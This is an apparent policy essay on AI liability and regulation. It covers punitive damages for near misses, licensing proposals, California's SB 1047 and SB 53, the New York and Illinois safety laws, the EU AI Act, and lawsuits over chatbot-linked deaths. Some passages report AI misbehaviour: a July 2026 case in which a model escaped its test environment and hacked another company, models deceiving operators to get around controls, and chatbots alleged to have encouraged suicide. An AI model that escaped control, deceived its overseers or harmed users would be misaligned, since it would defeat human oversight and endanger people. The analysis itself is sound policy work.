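If the developer facing the $10 billion award takes a precaution that halves the chance of the smaller accident, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, its expected punitive damages fall from $100 million to $50 million. If the precaution also halves the chance of a catastrophe, society's expected loss from catastrophe falls by the same $50 million, and the developer has the right incentive to pay for the precaution.

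But suppose the precaution reduces the chance of a catastrophe by only a tenth. Society then gains $10 million, while the developer still saves $50 million, so the developer might overspend on a measure that does little to prevent catastrophe. An award of $2 billion would reduce its saving to the same $10 million. The rest of the punitive damages should then attach to accidents whose prevention would do more to lower the chance of a catastrophe. If a model gives a patient the wrong dose because it misread a number, fixing that error would do almost nothing to stop the model deceiving its operators, so the accident should carry little or no extra charge.

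### Can a court estimate the risk?

A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. In the example, the award would be $100 billion if the jury accepted an estimate of 1 in 10,000 from one side's expert, or $100 million if it accepted an estimate of 1 in 10 million from the other's.

Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the risk's size. He argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it can study how the system failed. He also told Filan that juries need not be accurate as long as they do not err consistently in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

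The second reply is persuasive when a failure reveals something new, such as a system that hides its actions. The first overlooks that damages require a more precise estimate than regulation does. An official can require a $50 million safeguard after deciding only that it is worth more than that, while the size of a jury's award depends directly on the jury's estimate. The third reply fails when developers cannot pay. A company with $20 billion could pay only a fifth of a $100 billion award, but it would pay all of an award that was far too low. Overestimates would therefore not offset underestimates, and developers would expect to pay too little.

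### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award to a couple whose compensatory damages were $1 million. It held that few punitive awards more than nine times compensatory damages would satisfy due process. At that ratio, an accident would have to cause about $1.1 billion in harm to support a $10 billion punitive award. The victims of the drug trial could receive up to $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what Weil proposes.

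Weil acknowledges the difficulty but says that some precedents support higher ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that potential harm counts only if it is harm to the plaintiff. Almost everyone whom an AI catastrophe might kill would be outside the lawsuit, which is probably a bigger obstacle to Weil's plan than the ratio.

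The requirement of malice or recklessness may be less of a problem than Weil fears. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it admitted releasing a dangerous model whose behaviour it could not control. A legislature could also remove the requirement by statute, but not the constitutional limits. A legislature might avoid those limits by charging developers a fee after a near miss, although Weil's plan would then look much more like regulation.

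### Developers that cannot pay

Punitive damages of $10 billion might bankrupt a small developer, so Weil relies on compulsory insurance. A developer could not deploy its system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to provide enough capital. This requirement would work much like a licence issued by an insurer instead of an official, and Weil accepts that it is partly a form of regulation. It would also help with developers that underestimate the danger, because a more cautious insurer would have to accept their assessment before risking its own money.

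How much insurance developers could buy is uncertain. Weil told Filan that existing policies reach about $10 billion, though Weil's article assumed that $1 trillion might be insurable. At the $10 million per life that US regulators typically use, $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that, without a cap, insurers would accept risks so large and hard to measure.

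Ramakrishnan applies Shavell's point that a judgment-proof firm has more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 1% with a $10 million safety programme, 0.5% with a $50 million programme and 0.1% with a $200 million programme. Under strict liability, moving from the first programme to the second would cost the developer another $40 million but cut its expected liability by only $25 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. Under negligence, the same move would eliminate its entire $50 million expected liability if a court accepted the second programme as reasonable care.

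His numbers support the second programme but not the third. The third would cost $200 million, far more than the developer could save under either rule, although it would reduce society's expected loss by another $800 million. Weil designed his punitive damages to close this kind of gap between the developer's savings and society's, but they can do so only if smaller accidents happen first.

### Fewer accidents, or none

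A developer facing huge awards for small accidents has a strong reason to prevent them, but might find cheap ways to do so that leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. For example, it could train a model to avoid the minor deceptions that lead to lawsuits without changing how the model would behave if it had a chance to escape human control. This would eliminate both the small accidents and the warning they provide. Weil's adjustment for shared precautions should reduce this problem, but a court can apply it only if it knows which precautions work against both dangers. He concedes that the most cost-effective precautions against small accidents might not reduce the catastrophic risk as much, but sees no strong reason to expect this.

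Chen and colleagues built an economic model of AI products that can cause both ordinary and extreme losses. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can leave society better off. But when companies can direct research at the extreme risk, no liability rule produces the best result, and regulation that limits this risk can do better. These results support Weil's basic idea of charging extra for ordinary accidents, but not his wish to make liability the main instrument.

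Weil says that his plan works poorly if a catastrophe comes without warning, because developers and their insurers would never expect to pay the punitive damages. He calculates that if there were 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, or $10 trillion if that amount were $10 billion. If there were only ten accidents, the limit would be $100 billion. He would then consider requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

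An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence that warnings happen. An OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's systems, which Ramakrishnan cites as proof that such dangers are real. The incident closely resembles the near misses Weil has in mind for systems that act against their operators' wishes. It is less informative about whether there would be a warning before a terrorist used a model to make a virus. A failed attempt might injure nobody, leaving no one who could sue, and the first successful attempt could be the catastrophe.

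### Main instrument or gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Lawsuits can take years and most settle, so courts set few precedents, and judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to assess a developer's precautions. The developers most likely to go ahead despite the threat of a lawsuit may be those that most underestimate the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues would still keep tort law after regulation arrived, because it can deal with risks that officials did not predict, it adds to the cost of breaking safety rules, and a company would find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency.

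Weil replied that liability deals with the basic problem that developers gain from taking risks other people bear. A regulator has to guess which precautions are worthwhile, and knows less about the technology than the companies do. Under strict liability the developer has to work that out, and gains from inventing new precautions as well as adopting established ones. He also rejects a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do that for the most powerful AI systems, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

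Weil's argument about new precautions is good, because a company can often satisfy a rule, or a negligence standard, by doing what its competitors do. But one of tort law's main advantages is that it already exists, and his plan gives that up. He thinks courts would move too slowly and wants legislation on strict liability, punitive damages and insurance. If Congress has to pass a major AI law in either case, his liability rules will not take effect sooner than regulation. Weil also accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for open-weight releases and for protecting models from foreign governments' hackers.

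By 2026 Ramakrishnan had become more critical of relying on tort law alone. He still defended negligence as the best basis for lawsuits, but called regulation before harm occurs "urgently required", partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, he is one of the leaders of an American Law Institute project on AI liability. His views may reach judges through that project, because state courts often follow the institute's published statements of tort law.

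## Licensing proposals and the laws passed for AI developers, 2023–2026

Ramakrishnan's call for regulation before harm occurs leaves open how strict it should be. Several prominent proposals in 2023 would have required a government licence for frontier models, the most capable AI models. No US state has adopted a licensing requirement. California, New York and Illinois instead require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union also lets companies release models without permission, but since August 2026 its officials have been able to demand that a company take a dangerous model off the market.

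### Proposals for a licence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. He also called for audits by outside experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control.

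In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a more detailed case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that a model's dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that those abilities spread quickly once someone steals or publishes the weights. They proposed government safety standards, registration of developers and an authority with power to enforce the rules, possibly through licences. Requiring a licence only for release would be too late if someone stole the weights during testing, but requiring one before training would mean officials had to judge a model that did not yet exist.

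Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had led the May hearing, published an outline for a law in September 2023. Under their proposal, an independent body would license advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, as well as AI used for risky purposes such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test their models before release and report incidents afterwards.

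Two years later, the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require less. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. But the model would not have to pass, so a developer that gave the department everything it wanted could release the model even after a bad result. Congress has not passed the bill. Altman had also changed his position by the time it was introduced. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

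### Objections to licensing

Critics suspected that Altman had asked for a rule his company could meet more easily than its rivals could. Supporters answered that a licence would apply only to the few companies able to pay for enormous training runs. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million, they would add 5% to a $100 million training run, which is unlikely to decide who could compete. Delay might matter more, because an established company could keep selling its approved model while a newcomer waited six months for permission, by which time the newcomer's model might be out of date. A deadline for the agency's decision would help, but it would also pressure officials to approve models they had not finished checking.

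A licensing agency would also need a standard to apply. Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that regulators had the technical tools or the staff to license models well. Tests can reveal a danger, such as a model explaining how to make a nerve agent, but they can miss one if the tester doesn't try hard enough. An official approval could then give the public false confidence. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that the science of testing was immature, and suggested starting with risk assessments and outside scrutiny while standards improved. An agency can also check some precautions, such as how the developer protects the weights from theft, without certifying that a model is safe. This answers the objection well, but it supports a much more modest licence than the one Altman described.

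Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours open models, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer, whose manufacturer cannot make it safe against every use. If developers had to guarantee safety, he argued, they could never publish weights, and a few companies would keep the most powerful models for themselves. He wanted the law to punish harmful uses instead.

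Howard is probably right that a strict licence would end the publication of the most capable models' weights, because a developer cannot repair or recall the copies. Whether that would be too great a loss depends on how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in 2024 that most studies of misuse had not measured this. The evidence for restrictions has since become stronger, partly because of OpenAI's June 2026 report on biological threats.

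### California's SB 1047

California nearly enacted a much stricter law than any US state has now. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

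SB 1047 would not have required a licence, because the developer would have made the judgment itself, without needing an official's approval. But the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

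OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener accepted many of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Supporters of open models feared that developers might be held responsible for what other people did with modified copies of their models. The final version shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model, but this did not satisfy most of these critics.

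California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. His point about small models was fair, but it was a weak reason to leave large models unregulated too.

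Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise him. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same computing threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, SB 53 left out the "kill switch" and the outside audits that earlier proposals would have required.

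### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois copied much of it. The comparison below follows the final text of each law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the New York State Senate (2026) bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

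| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
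| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audits from 1 January 2028 |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require a public report with each new frontier model and regular confidential summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's law does not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). These protections mainly cover employees whose job is to manage these risks,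 so an ordinary engineer who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

The safety plan matters most because a large developer that breaks its own plan breaks the law. The plan must describe how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, how it responds if so, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. But the developer chooses its own policy on each of these. A plan saying that the company rarely uses outside evaluators would arguably meet the duty to describe its approach to them. The company could also weaken its plan later if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company with a careful plan therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague plan.

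The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause for failing to report mentions only large developers.

New York's law was originally stricter. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE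 Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's financial regulator has a new office that can write further reporting rules. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, release or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with that office. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office cannot reject it on the grounds that the model is dangerous. A developer that does not file may owe $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. Illinois has nearly the same rule.

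Illinois went further than the other states by requiring audits. The auditor will be able to read unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the bill's signing date as 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, and only five senators voted against it.

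An auditor should catch a company that promises tests and doesn't run them. But the audit measures compliance with the law and the company's own plan, so an accurate audit could approve a developer that followed a weak plan. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either from holding a financial interest in the other and bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

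### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws to help create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognizing independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI risks. These organizations must show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, and the agency may suspend or drop any that do not. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

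No developer has to hire one of these organizations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the scheme voluntary, and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* rules out making an audit a condition of releasing a model. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write standards for minimum legal compliance and for more advanced safety. The final law instead has the recognized bodies propose their own tests and methods. If someone sues a developer, the court may consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

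SB 813 may matter most in Illinois, where developers will need auditors starting on the date of California's deadline for publishing its criteria. Recognition by California would be good evidence that a body has the competence Illinois requires.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks. It places the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and a developer with 20,000 chips would reach it in about two weeks, on the assumptions used earlier for Biden's order.

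A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller general-purpose model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, which no US state agency can do.

The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's rules unless they pose systemic risk.

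The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days and a death within ten. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

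On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's maximum of $1 million.

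The Commission can act only after the developer has notified it of the model or it has discovered a problem some other way, so the Act does not provide for approval before release. The Commission's power also ends at the EU's borders. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in California. If the model then escaped or helped someone make a virus, it could still cause harm in Paris.

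### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so California has the only state law with a track record so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The group said the company's safety plan required certain safeguards for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods, but admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous.

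The dispute shows how SB 53 can work, since outsiders could compare a published promise with what the company did. But it also shows how a company can benefit from unclear wording in its own plan. No penalty under SB 53, and no fine or withdrawal under the EU's new powers, appears to have become public by early December 2026.

OpenAI could argue that California's SB 53 did not require it to report the July 2026 hack by its escaped model, even though the hack was the kind of near miss that Weil hopes will warn society of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the hack. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialized. The most plausible remaining ground for requiring a report is that the model deceived its developer to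 get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU's code is better on this point because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident even if nobody is injured.

### Models that the state laws miss

None of the three state laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and none gives an official the power to stop a model from running. If a developer reported that its model could help a novice make smallpox, the state could pass the report to other agencies and later seek a penalty if the developer had broken the plan, but it would need another law to stop the model. The FRONTIER Act and other 2026 federal bills would create a power to stop models.

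The size thresholds also leave out some dangerous systems, most clearly biological models. The protein model ESM3 reached only 1% of the state threshold and 10% of the EU's. A version trained with more computing might still fall outside the state laws, which apply only to models trained on broad data and able to do many different tasks. A model trained only on viral genomes would probably fall outside them at any size. No state has copied the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

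Smaller general models can also fall below the state threshold. On the earlier assumptions, DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 4% of the chip time needed to reach it. Developers have since found more ways to get better results from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. It may also start to cover large models that are no longer near the frontier.

A revenue threshold measures how much a company sells rather than how dangerous its models are. A start-up can raise billions of dollars before it has any customers, so it could use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and still have no duty to publish a safety plan. This is also the stage when it may have the fewest staff working on safety.

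Defenders of these thresholds point out that a developer knows its revenue and planned computing before training begins, but can't know a model's abilities until it has built and tested it. This makes computing a sensible first filter. The thresholds also spare universities and small companies from rules meant for the largest developers. But a law could keep the filter and also cover models that fail a specific test, for example by giving reliable help with a listed pathogen. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law may then be needed. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

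### The federal order against state AI laws

Technology companies and the Trump administration have argued that developers should not have to follow different rules in each of the fifty states. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill also failed.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) notes that the order does not itself cancel any state law. The order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. It also threatened to withhold about $21 billion in broadband funds from states that kept the listed laws. The only state law it named was Colorado's law against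 algorithmic discrimination.

The legal basis for this was weak. Congress displaced state rules on airline fares by statute, but Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the administration was seeking the same uniformity through lawsuits and executive action alone. The threat to broadband money had a similar weakness. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call (*State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026) that the executive has limited power to change the terms of grants Congress created.

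The administration also applied political pressure. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah a memo opposing HB 286, a Republican-sponsored bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The memo called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal reasons. The memo suggested that the administration's opposition extended to laws on catastrophic risk, although the order had not named any such law.

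Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI discrimination law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. The department argued that the law would make developers discriminate by race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

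Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general had joined the request for a delay because legislators might soon replace the law. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a replacement bill that dropped mandatory bias audits and moved the start date to January 2027. The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without a ruling on the order or on the Colorado law.

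The Colorado case does little to predict how a challenge to SB 53 would fare, because SB 53 does not concern discrimination. A challenger might argue that one state should not regulate a national industry, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. Free speech could be a stronger ground, because SB 53 forces companies to publish their views on risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. A safety plan is closer to the factual disclosures that courts often allow, such as warnings about a product's dangers, though a company might argue that its estimate of a future catastrophe is an opinion.

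The order did little to deter state legislators. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following month.

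## Liability bills, insurance and lawsuits, 2024–2026

California's SB 53 makes AI developers publish safety plans, but it creates no new liability for harm their models cause, according to Sen. Scott Wiener's office. Victims must still rely on general tort law, most of which judges developed long before AI chatbots existed. Since 2024 the European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products to cover software, and US legislators have proposed both widening and limiting developers' liability. Families have begun suing over deaths and violence they blame on AI models.

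### Europe's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability laws. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

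A European Parliament committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission said it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and it formally did so that October. The February announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI rules at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

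The other proposal became law as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. It also treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

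Suppose an AI system that sets insulin doses gives a hospital patient a fatal overdose. The family must prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the death, but the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the system was defective.

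The court must also presume a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the evidence is still too technical for the family to prove its case, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules should help with the problem Kierans and colleagues describe, that AI companies disclose too little for outsiders to establish liability.

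The directive would be less helpful to the victims of someone who used a chatbot to make a toxin. A manufacturer remains fully liable when a criminal's act contributes to the harm, but the victims must first show that the model was defective. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's answer is only information. In 2021 the EU's highest court used similar reasoning under the old law. A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

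The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It leaves out purely financial losses, damage to property used only for work, breaches of privacy, and discrimination. If a defective AI system shut down a power grid for a week, the relatives of people who died could claim compensation, but a factory could not recover the value of its lost production under the directive.

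The old law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect at €70 million. The new directive removes that option, which matters for a catastrophe, but it doesn't require manufacturers to hold insurance or enough assets to pay. Manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. A developer whose model showed an ability nobody had predicted would probably raise this defence.

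### Bills to widen or limit liability in the United States

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would establish by statute that an AI system is a product. Victims could sue in federal court and win by proving that the developer was careless, failed to give adequate warnings or broke an express promise. They could also win without proving carelessness if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

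The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not easily argue that they were outside its control. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover from the company that deployed the system. This would help after an ordinary accident, but a deployer such as a hospital or bank probably could not pay for a catastrophe that had bankrupted a large developer.

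In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to develop products with safety in mind. According to the bill's findings, developers would also benefit from more predictable rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises a fairness problem, because the bill would apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it. Making companies pay for past conduct cannot make that conduct safer, so Durbin's argument does not support applying the bill retroactively.

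Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead have limited developers' liability for "critical harm". The bill uses this term for at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would be liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

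| | AI LEAD Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| What victims of a mass-casualty attack must show | That the developer's carelessness or a defect in the system was a legal cause of their harm | That the developer acted intentionally or recklessly, if it had met the publication rules |
| Who can pay if the developer is insolvent | The company that deployed the system | Nobody named in the bill |
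| Status | Introduced in the Senate; no further progress by late August 2026 | In a Senate committee in April 2026; Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |

Under SB 3444, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages for causing 99 deaths but not for causing 100. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill's test of intent or recklessness is not the usual one for highly dangerous activities, where courts often ignore the defendant's state of mind.

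By May, OpenAI had changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes OpenAI's written testimony, in which the company stated that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for its contribution to common safety standards. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted in July.

A limit on liability can be reasonable if victims get something in return. The Price-Anderson Act caps what reactor owners pay, but it also guarantees a pool of money and removes several defences after a severe accident. SB 3444 offered victims no fund and required no insurance, and the developer would have written its own safety protocol.

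### Suits over deaths and violence

In February 2024 a 14-year-old Florida boy, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

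The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents rely partly on the test of what an ordinary consumer would expect. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases against OpenAI together under one judge, National Law Review reported. The court did this for efficiency and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

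Cases in which a user harmed someone else are closer to the problem of misuse. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut. A case in state court concerns his mother's death, and his estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that his family was spying on him.

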